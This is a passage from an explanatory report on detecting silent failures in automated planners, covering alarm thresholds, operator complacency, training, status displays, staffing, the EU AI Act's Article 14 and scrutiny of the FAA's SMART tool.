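times as likely from a faulty planner as from a healthy one. If a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm, this ratio is 1, and the 1 per cent threshold is the right one. If a miss costs 100 times as much, the best threshold gives false alarms in about 0.24 per cent of healthy hours and catches 97 per cent of faults, and 29 per cent of its alarms are real. An engineer can therefore set the threshold correctly and still have mostly false alarms.

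The formula assumes that operators respond to every alarm in the same way. If false alarms lead them to ignore real ones, each false alarm does more harm than just wasting the time spent checking it, and the best threshold is higher.

### Requiring two alarms

Engineers can also combine two monitors like the one above so that the operator hears an alarm only when both go off. If the monitors make their errors independently, the chance of a false alarm in a healthy hour is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and the chance of catching a fault is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent.

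| Rule | Faults missed in 100,000 hours | False alarms in 100,000 hours | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Both of two monitors | 2 | 10 | 91% |
| Either of two monitors | 0.01 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Any two of three monitors | 0.03 | 30 | 77% |

Compared with using a single monitor, requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm doubles the missed faults to 2 per cent but cuts false alarms by a factor of 100. Raising one monitor's threshold until its false alarms were as rare would miss 18 per cent of faults. Requiring any two of three monitors to agree reduces both missed faults and false alarms compared with a single monitor.

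These gains depend on the two monitors making errors independently. If they share 10 per cent of their errors, both raise a false alarm in about 0.11 per cent of healthy hours, and only 48 per cent of the joint alarms are real. A single monitor that uses its own next reading to confirm an alarm may gain even less, because whatever distorted the first reading often distorts the next.

Requiring monitors to agree before raising an alarm also makes sense only if they detect the same fault. A frozen wind feed doesn't stop a heartbeat, and a stopped planner may produce no forecasts for a residual test to score. An alarm that requires both the heartbeat monitor and the residual test to trigger may therefore miss both faults. Monitors for different faults should each be able to raise an alarm, and their false alarms then add up.

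### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An operator can depend on an alarm system in two ways, which the psychologist Joachim Meyer named compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other work when it is silent. Too much reliance is complacency. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed failures reduce reliance.

An operator who has stopped complying with alarms is slow to check them or switches them off. An operator who has stopped relying on silence keeps searching the raw data, which protects against misses but takes attention from other work.

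Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared two alert thresholds in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a simple stand-in for flying, while a small traffic display in the corner showed other aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and about half came within three miles. The alert system for these conflicts was right 75 per cent of the time in both experiments, with 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events in one, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other.

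With the alert that raised more false alarms, pilots took about a second longer to respond to conflicts when the steering was easy, which suggests lower compliance. Their steering error was about 11 per cent smaller, which suggests that they trusted the alert when it was silent and spent less time checking the traffic. They were also much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, an improvement equivalent to a rise from about 83 to 95 per cent correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, but slower pilots may have seen more of each encounter before they answered.

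The result supports a low threshold only where events are common. About 70 per cent of the alerts in the second experiment were real, compared with 9 per cent in the example above, and Wickens and Colcombe warned against extending the result to cases like that example.

In other experiments, false alarms did more harm than misses. Rein and colleagues tabulated a 2007 flight simulation by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, in which students had an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time. One version caught every event but raised a false alarm on 80 per cent of the non-events. Students using it did more than two standard deviations worse than students with no aid on both measures in the table. The other version raised no false alarms but missed 80 per cent of events. Students using it did one standard deviation worse than unaided students on one measure and slightly better on the other, but neither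 difference was statistically significant. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damaged both reliance and compliance, whereas misses seemed to damage only reliance. A likely reason is that people notice every false alarm but notice a miss only if they find the event themselves.

An operator can also mistake a correct silence for a miss. In the 2016 simulation with eight controllers, Willems and colleagues recorded a controller asking "How are you two not red?" about two aircraft due to pass roughly six miles apart. Conflict Probe correctly showed no red alert, because the limit is five miles. It had shown a yellow one, but on the second screen, where the controller wasn't looking.

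### How accurate an aid must be to help

Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 the accuracy below which people do better without an aid. They collected 16 studies with 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2, depending on whether the aid made a statistically significant difference and in which direction. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70 per cent accuracy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77 per cent.

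Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise for the FAA in 2012, using 12 studies and 34 comparisons. They measured the size of each effect instead of scoring its significance, because a small study can miss a large effect. Their line was

gain = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64,

with the gain in standard deviations. It crosses zero at 65 per cent, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 per cent. Accuracy explained only 24 per cent of the variation in the gains.

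The estimate is fragile for several reasons:

- Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them the line would have no crossing point to estimate.
- Most of the participants were novices. Rein and colleagues point out that experienced controllers already perform well, so even an aid that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time might harm them.
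- Rein and colleagues counted only one study as air traffic control research. In that study, qualified controllers did moderately better with an aid that caught every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of cases, all of them false alarms. An aid that raised no false alarms but missed a third of the conflicts made almost no difference.

Improving Conflict Probe did not settle whether it was accurate enough, because the answer still depended on whether correct silences counted. With the best settings that Rein and colleagues examined for Washington traffic, the probe was right in 96 per cent of cases if all correct silences counted and in 19 per cent if none did. The first figure is far above the confidence interval and the second far below it. For Chicago the figures were 95 and 24 per cent. The 65 per cent threshold is ambiguous in the same way, because some of the 12 studies counted no correct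 silences, while in others they made up as much as 95 per cent of events.

Whether accuracy counts correct silences matters more when faults are rare. The monitor in the worked example is right 99 per cent of the time if correct silences are counted and 9 per cent if they are not. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time if they are counted, but would catch no faults. An overall accuracy of 65 or 70 per cent therefore does not show whether a monitor of rare faults is good enough.

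Positive predictive value avoids this problem because it leaves out correct silences, and controllers can easily understand a ratio of false alerts to true ones. But Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between positive predictive value and how much an aid helped. In one visual search experiment, an aid improved performance by one to two standard deviations even though only 23 per cent of its alerts were correct. The participants were students with no other task, so a false alert did them little harm.

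The FAA then planned to find a threshold for controllers directly, by giving them versions of Conflict Probe that differed in accuracy. A software fault left the same settings in every run, so Willems and colleagues could not identify a minimum accuracy. Those settings were less accurate than the ones in service, but the probe still helped. With its alerts on the main radar display, controllers took less than half as long to correct a poor altitude instruction. But observers rated them slightly lower for planning ahead and awareness, because controllers tended to react to the probe instead of looking for conflicts.

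### Whether false alarms make operators ignore real ones

Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and there is good laboratory evidence for it. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An operator who answered 9 per cent of the alarms in the worked example at random would respond to about nine of the 99 faults the monitor caught.

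Field data from air traffic control are less clear. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered or late-answered true alerts, or more losses of separation, so the study found no sign that false alerts taught controllers to ignore real ones. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared.

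This is the best evidence against the cry-wolf effect in working controllers, but it comes from only five facilities, which is few for a comparison. Also, if controllers usually act before the alert, their response times mostly reflect how well they watch the traffic, rather than whether they would heed an alert that surprised them.

Estimates of how many alerts are useless vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. An alert can be correct and still be a nuisance if the controller already knows about the conflict. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated the share of nuisance alerts from how long alerts lasted, how many got a response, and when the response came:

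| | Conflict alerts | Low-altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres | 62% | 91% |
| Airport areas | 44% | 61% |

The method does not account for the cry-wolf effect. If a controller ignores a valid alert out of distrust, the lack of a response makes the alert look like a nuisance.

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a far more extreme case. Over 11 months, the short-term conflict alert in a region of West African upper airspace went off 315 times, and experts judged 313 of the alerts false. Controllers there had other tools for anticipating conflicts, including a flight-plan probe. The study warns that they may come to disregard alerts in general, especially if the false ones sound the same as other alarms. Two real alerts were too few to measure whether controllers had become slower to respond.

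On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board both. The case shows how hard it is to identify an alert's effect, even after a detailed investigation. According to the investigators' analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), a conflict alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision. Less than two seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. The crew said they had an aircraft in sight, and the controller again let them keep their own distance. The rules called for the controller to issue a safety alert to an aircraft in unsafe proximity, giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction such as a turn or climb. The investigators concluded that such an alert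 could have averted the collision.

Alerts were common at the airport, and Wilson (2026) listed desensitisation as a concern in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the safety board. But the controller responded to the alert quickly, though too mildly, and the investigators attributed the mild response mainly to workload and the expectation that the helicopter crew would stay clear, as crews usually did. The tower supervisor didn't remember the alert at all, which could be a sign of the cry-wolf effect, but the investigators blamed complacency and reduced alertness after more than two hours in the supervisor's position without a break.

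The laboratory and field results may differ because controllers can check a conflict alert in seconds by looking at the screen to see whether the two aircraft's paths cross. An alarm that the planner's forecasts have drifted takes longer to check, because the operator would have to compare predictions with arrivals or call a technician. The cry-wolf effect is therefore more likely for alarms about the planner than for alarms about the traffic, although the field studies cover only traffic alarms.

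Even a false alarm shows that the monitor is running. A centre that raises the threshold will get fewer alarms, so it needs heartbeats and test events to confirm that the monitor is still running.

### Alerts that state their own likelihood

A single-level alert looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak. A graded alert has several levels, so the operator can respond immediately to a strong warning and briefly delay checking a weak one.

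The monitor in the worked example could have two levels. It would show a red alert above the threshold that gives false alarms in 0.01 per cent of healthy hours, and an amber alert between that and the 1 per cent threshold. Over 100,000 hours, it would raise:

| Level | Real | False | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 82 | 10 | 89% |
| Amber | 17 | 989 | 1.6% |

Operators can now trust the red alerts. But one fault in six raises an amber alert, and about 60 amber alerts are false for each real one, so operators are likely to learn to ignore them. Grading the alerts shows operators more of the monitor's evidence but doesn't add to it.

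Controllers had a similar experience with Conflict Probe, whose yellow alerts are weaker warnings than its red ones. In the 2016 simulation, they found the many yellow alerts on the main display a nuisance. With the improved software and only red alerts on that display, they reported no nuisance alerts. The improved probe also recalculates both aircraft's paths just before it shows an alert, and holds the alert back if the conflict has become too unlikely for the time remaining. Yet several controllers wanted some warning of near misses, though they disagreed about how close the aircraft should be to trigger one, giving answers from 5.5 to 8 miles.

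Experiments on graded alerts give mixed results. In a 1988 study by Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz, people with a difficult main task did better on the task that had alerts when the alerts included likelihood information. Likelihood information also improved accuracy in the visual search experiment with many false alerts.

Wickens and Colcombe expected the same from their student pilots and also gave them a middle level, an amber border or the spoken words "traffic traffic". The middle level brought no overall benefit. In the experiment with equal misses and false alarms, the pilots steered about 7 per cent worse with the graded alert than with the simple one. This may be because the middle level covered only aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, on either side of the limit, and about half of these were conflicts. An alert that is right half the time gives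 the pilot a reason to look but no indication of whether there is a conflict.

Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007), in *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*, gave 24 pilots a three-level alert that sorted encounters by how close the aircraft would come. Rein and colleagues calculated that the alert, when it was right 83 per cent of the time, improved one measure by about one standard deviation and barely changed the other. Neither result was statistically significant.

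After the Reagan National collision, the NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts more noticeable and meaningful according to the severity of the conflict, and train controllers to use them. A single scale for severity and likelihood works well when two aircraft are 20 seconds from a collision, because the conflict is both severe and near-certain. But a possible head-on conflict 15 minutes away is severe and unlikely, and a frozen wind feed may be certain but harmless for the next half-hour. For alarms about the planner itself, a designer needs to decide whether a colour stands for severity or likelihood, because an operator who reads amber as "probably nothing" will respond differently from one who reads it as "not urgent yet".

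## Organising work so that operators can still detect failures

Operators who use an automated planner become supervisors of a machine, and supervising requires different screens, training and staffing from doing the work by hand. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) made this argument for the US Army in *The Human Side of Automation*, drawing partly on experience with the Patriot missile system. In both Gulf wars, the system engaged ballistic missiles automatically while its operators monitored it. It also misclassified some tracks and attacked friendly forces unacceptably often, particularly in the second war. Hawley and colleagues wrote that in many such settings nobody understood well what the supervisor's role involves, how to support it or how to train people for it.

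### Whether people can monitor a reliable machine

Some researchers doubt that any training or staffing can make supervision work. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a screen on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and concluded that an automatic alarm has to do that job. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review of the experiments, found that both beginners and experts become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome this. Telling staff to be more vigilant after a missed failure is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

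A common argument for relying on operators is that people detect faults that no designer foresaw. On the Cambrian Coast line, a driver reported the failure after every automatic check had passed. Automatic checks also initially missed the personal assistant's silent incidents, most of which people found.

The driver and the assistant's user had some idea of what the output should look like because they were using it, even though neither was watching for faults. Someone watching a quiet alarm list has no such expectation. This suggests leaving foreseeable faults to machine monitors and giving operators regular work in which they produce their own answers. It doesn't justify relying on people when time is short, since these faults went unnoticed for hours or even weeks.

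### Periods of manual control

The most direct way to keep operators producing their own answers is to give them the task back from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested this in a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, with three 30-minute sessions and a routine that monitored the engines. There were three arrangements:

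- In one group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session and then handed it back.
- In another, participants did so only if they had been detecting too few failures.
- The control groups left the task to the machine throughout.

All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. Two groups then did the task manually for a period, and when automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than before. The experiment followed them for only about 40 more minutes, so it can't show whether the benefit would last a whole shift.

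Ten minutes of manual control in every 90 adds up to about 53 minutes in an eight-hour shift. The workload may be a bigger obstacle than the time. If a controller can handle 18 aircraft with a planner but only 12 by hand, a manual period needs either lighter traffic or a second controller.

Choosing people by their performance would take up less time overall, but it requires a score for each person. In the laboratory, the routine failed often enough to provide one. A real planner fails too rarely, so a control room would have to plant failures to find out who misses them.

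*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* recommends that automation do less when things become quiet, because too little work can be as harmful as too much. It lists several studies in which shifting tasks between person and machine improved performance and awareness, reduced workload and preserved skills. In one of them, Brian Hilburn and colleagues (1997) tested military air traffic controllers with a tool that planned descents. The controllers' workload rose least between light and heavy traffic when the tool was on only in heavy traffic. This result concerns professionals' workload, not their ability to detect a failed tool. Controllers who work without the tool only in light traffic also get no practice doing so in heavy traffic, when a failure would do the most harm.

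If the planner keeps running in the background during a manual period, software can compare its plans with the operator's decisions. On the 90-minute pattern, this could take up to 80 minutes to reveal a lasting fault. That is little better than the 88 minutes detection took in Ohio, so manual periods are mainly useful for keeping people alert and skilled.

### Training with failures

Employers can also let people experience failures in training before they face one at work. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students (one later excluded) who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that it could fail. During an hour of practice with ten faults, the aid raised no alarm for two of them for half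 the students, and the researchers told these students afterwards how many faults they had detected. The other half practised with an aid that always worked.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two of the 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

| | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |
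| Readings opened per minute while nothing seemed wrong | 19.1 | 14.4 |

The warned group did nearly as well by the second missed alarm, probably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In a control room, people might die as a result of that first missed alarm.

The training had no effect on how students handled wrong advice. About 74 per cent accepted the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier study by the same laboratory found the opposite pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't check the system more often when no alarm was showing. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of each main function. For a planner, these should include at least a missing alert, a frozen display and a plausible but wrong plan.

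Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that a single early failure can be enough to make operators check an automated aid more carefully. The aid gave half of 88 engineering students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, 4.5 per cent of that half accepted another wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4 per cent of those who had seen only correct ones. In the groups that worked longest, students who had seen the early failure opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others, and didn't take significantly longer to decide. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level, which could be a drawback if operators then ignore a planner that is usually right.

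Adding failures to existing practice sessions takes little extra training time. The larger drawback is that the students who had practised with missed alarms later opened about a third more readings in quiet periods, and every extra reading takes attention from something else.

According to the review of complacency, neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training could still reduce the bias if "prevent" means eliminate, since 18 per cent of the trained students still overlooked the first missed alarm. The larger gap is that both experiments tested students within hours of the experience. A controller may go years between the simulator and a real failure, so a centre would need to repeat the training and measure how quickly the benefit fades.

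### Displays that show when to doubt the planner

Operators can check a planner against their own expectations only if they can see what it is working from. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), an article by a NASA researcher for air traffic staff, recommends that designers show a system's current state, any change it is about to make, and whether the conditions for that change are missing. Barshi's example is Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983. Its autopilot had stayed in a mode that held a fixed heading instead of switching to the one that followed the planned route, and the crew probably didn't notice.

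For a planner, a status line could cover data age, uncertainty and assumptions:

- Wind data from 13:40, next update due 13:50.
- Arrival times accurate to within 69 seconds; normal margin 49.
- Assumes that the western route is open and that Flight 212 will turn at the next waypoint.

The last item is the most useful to an experienced operator, who may know that an assumption is false before any sensor detects it. For example, a dispatcher who has just heard that a tree has fallen on a line can see at once that the planner still treats the line as in service.

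There is limited evidence that displays showing a planner's reasoning help operators detect failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for human oversight, suggests that explanations and information about uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight. But in the driving experiment with silent failures, showing drivers what the car had detected and planned had no significant direct effect on takeovers. Air traffic controllers have watched Project Bluebird's agents with the agents' reasoning displayed and made useful comments, but this work did not measure how often they detected failures.

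Reading three status lines takes perhaps 10 seconds, or one minute an hour if the operator does it every 10 minutes. People soon stop reading a line that almost never changes, but if it were hidden until something went wrong, the operator couldn't tell whether its absence meant that all was well or that the check had stopped working. A compromise is to always show the time of the last completed forecast and show the other items only when they pass a limit.

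### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An operator who writes down an answer before seeing the planner's can't simply adopt the planner's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think first, using 199 online participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Those made to think first accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so control-room operators might complain about similar designs.

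In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues ran one of the few tests with professionals, in which nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. Committing early therefore protects against bad advice partly by making people less willing to change their minds, which also loses some of the benefit of good advice.

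For planners, the method has an advantage that these experiments didn't measure. An operator who chooses a route and then asks for the planner's choice is expecting an answer, so they will notice if none appears.

In a blind comparison, the operator decides before seeing the planner's recommendation, which takes as long as a full unaided decision. If a specialist reviews 30 reroutes an hour and needs 40 seconds to choose one unaided, doing this for every reroute takes 20 minutes of each hour. Doing it for a random one in ten takes two minutes. If a fault spoiled every recommendation, the first blind comparison would then come after 10 recommendations on average, or 20 minutes. That delay is acceptable for plans made hours ahead, but a conflict alert that gives two minutes' warning should not be hidden to test a controller's judgement.

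### Staffing, responsibility and a shared log

The measures described so far depend on having enough people and on those people being able to act on what they notice. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to appoint people to do oversight, train them and give them time for it. They warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates an illusion of control. Most of the evidence for the measures below comes from accident investigations, and nobody seems to have compared the measures in controlled trials.

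One named person should be responsible for keeping the planner working properly. Gaube and colleagues separate the people who correct individual outputs from those who look for trends over days or weeks. A controller can reject a bad reroute but has no time to notice that arrival errors have been growing for days. The named person would watch those errors, approve changes to settings and know when temporary fixes expire, since these can last too long: the temporary restriction on Guam's altitude warning lasted two and a half years. This person should also have the authority to take the planner out of service. Filling the role around the clock would take about five full-time staff, so most centres would probably add it to an existing post and accept the extra workload.

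A shared log lets operators combine weak signs of failure noticed by different people. In Ohio in 2003, different people had different clues that the alarms had failed. Suppose that a planner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, and that a certain odd observation is five times as likely if the planner is faulty. One such observation raises the probability of a fault only to 0.5 per cent, which hardly justifies a phone call. Three independent ones raise it to about 11 per cent, but only for someone who knows about all three. The log therefore has to include minor oddities, with the time and the name of whoever noticed them, and the next shift has to read it. Three reports of the same slow screen count as one observation.

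A control room needs enough staff to return to manual work if the planner fails. Suppose that 18 aircraft are in a sector and each stays for 15 minutes, so 1.2 enter and leave every minute. If the planner fails and the controller can handle only 12 by hand, six aircraft have to leave. That takes five minutes if neighbouring sectors stop sending traffic, and 10 minutes if they halve it. Until then, there is too much traffic for one person, so a second controller has to be close enough to help within a minute or two.

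Many American facilities would find this difficult. Ortutay and Funk report that the controllers' union has warned Congress of a shortage since at least 2015, and that roughly 3,000 of the 14,000 controllers it represents are trainees. Managers short of staff have a strong incentive to use the time a planner saves to handle more traffic.

**A rehearsed way to switch the planner off.** A stop button is easy to provide, but stopping a planner in the middle of its work leaves unfinished instructions behind. A drill could follow these steps:

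1. The controller announces the switch-off, and neighbouring sectors reduce the traffic they send.
2. The planner stops issuing instructions and lists those that it has issued but aircraft have not completed.
3. A second controller compares each of these with the radar picture and reissues or cancels it.
4. The named person records the time and starts looking for the cause.
5. The planner returns to service only after a test event has passed through the whole chain.

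Rehearsing at a quiet hour takes two people perhaps half an hour and also shows whether the backup works. The FAA discovered that a backup line had been cut only when it tried to use it in September 2026.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed general rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The overseers must be able to:

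- understand the system's limits and monitor it, including for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The article doesn't set a detection rate or a time limit, whereas satellite navigation rules specify both the chance of a silent failure and the seconds allowed for a warning. An overseer could therefore comply with the article and still miss most faults. The duty to remain aware is especially weak. Bahner and colleagues warned every student that the aid could fail, but 80 per cent of those who received only the warning didn't notice the first time it failed to raise an alarm.

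The Act's wording on over-reliance also fits wrong advice better than missing advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that automation bias in the Act means trusting an AI system's outputs too much. An operator who assumes that all is well because no alert has appeared is relying on the absence of an output. But the duty to monitor for malfunctions covers that case, and a regulator could test compliance by planting a silent fault and timing how long operators take to notice it.

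These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include safety components of electricity networks, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of certain regulated products.

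How many planners Article 14 will reach depends partly on the definition of a safety component. Under the Omnibus, software meant solely for efficiency or automation does not count as having a safety function. Suppliers state what their software is for, so a supplier could describe a grid planner as a tool for cutting costs. However, the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people, so a planner whose silence could lead to a blackout would be hard to exclude.

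Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the rules cover systems in service before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. A private grid company that installs a planner in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could run it for years outside Article 14.

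### Aviation rules in Europe and the FAA's approach

Article 14 reaches air traffic control indirectly. The Omnibus confirms that the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, is turning them into detailed specifications. Its 2026 paper for the UN aviation agency sorts AI systems by what is left for people to do:

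| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with the user or feeding into decisions |
| 1 | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while people cooperate with it and oversee it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

A planner that only recommends reroutes would be Level 1, and one that acts unless a controller vetoes it would probably be Level 2. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, and Unmanned Airspace reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on human factors. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. In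 June, before it had settled the rules for systems that people supervise, EASA extended its guidance to Level 3, which covers systems that work almost alone.

The FAA has relied on keeping SMART away from the systems that separate aircraft and on leaving decisions to people. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. Keeping SMART away from aircraft separation systems limits the direct harm a failure could do, but it doesn't help a specialist notice a missing forecast.

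### The request for an audit of SMART

House Democrats first asked the FAA to pause SMART. Their letter of 9 October 2026 asked how the tool would perform in severe weather or during equipment outages, and who would be responsible if one of its recommendations contributed to an accident, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that the signatories had heard from several sources that frontline staff had learned of the rollout only days in advance or not at all.

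On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which under its former name had investigated the Patriot failure, to audit SMART and the flow management system it belongs to. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists what they wanted examined:

- the FAA's safety risk assessments and its plans for testing and certifying the software;
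- whether it has measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability, and monitors performance continuously;
- staff training, and coordination with airlines and frontline workers;
- why it started in the crowded airspace around Washington.

A measurable reliability standard would bear most directly on silent failure, provided that it counted missing forecasts as well as wrong ones.

After the national expansion, two dozen Democrats wrote to the FAA on 24 November, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. They asked for a reply by 30 November with the validation data and the safeguards that would keep air traffic control running if SMART had an outage. They also raised reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. If those reports are true, they matter for detection too, because staff who fear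 retaliation are less likely to log the oddities they notice.

The FAA declined to comment in public and said it would answer the lawmakers directly. At the hearing on 1 December, Bedford told them that the agency had expanded SMART because aviation companies and other users wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region, and that it had embedded a safety officer in the project. MeriTalk does not report whether that officer can suspend the tool, and in its coverage of the hearing it mentions no decision by the Government Accountability Office on the audit.
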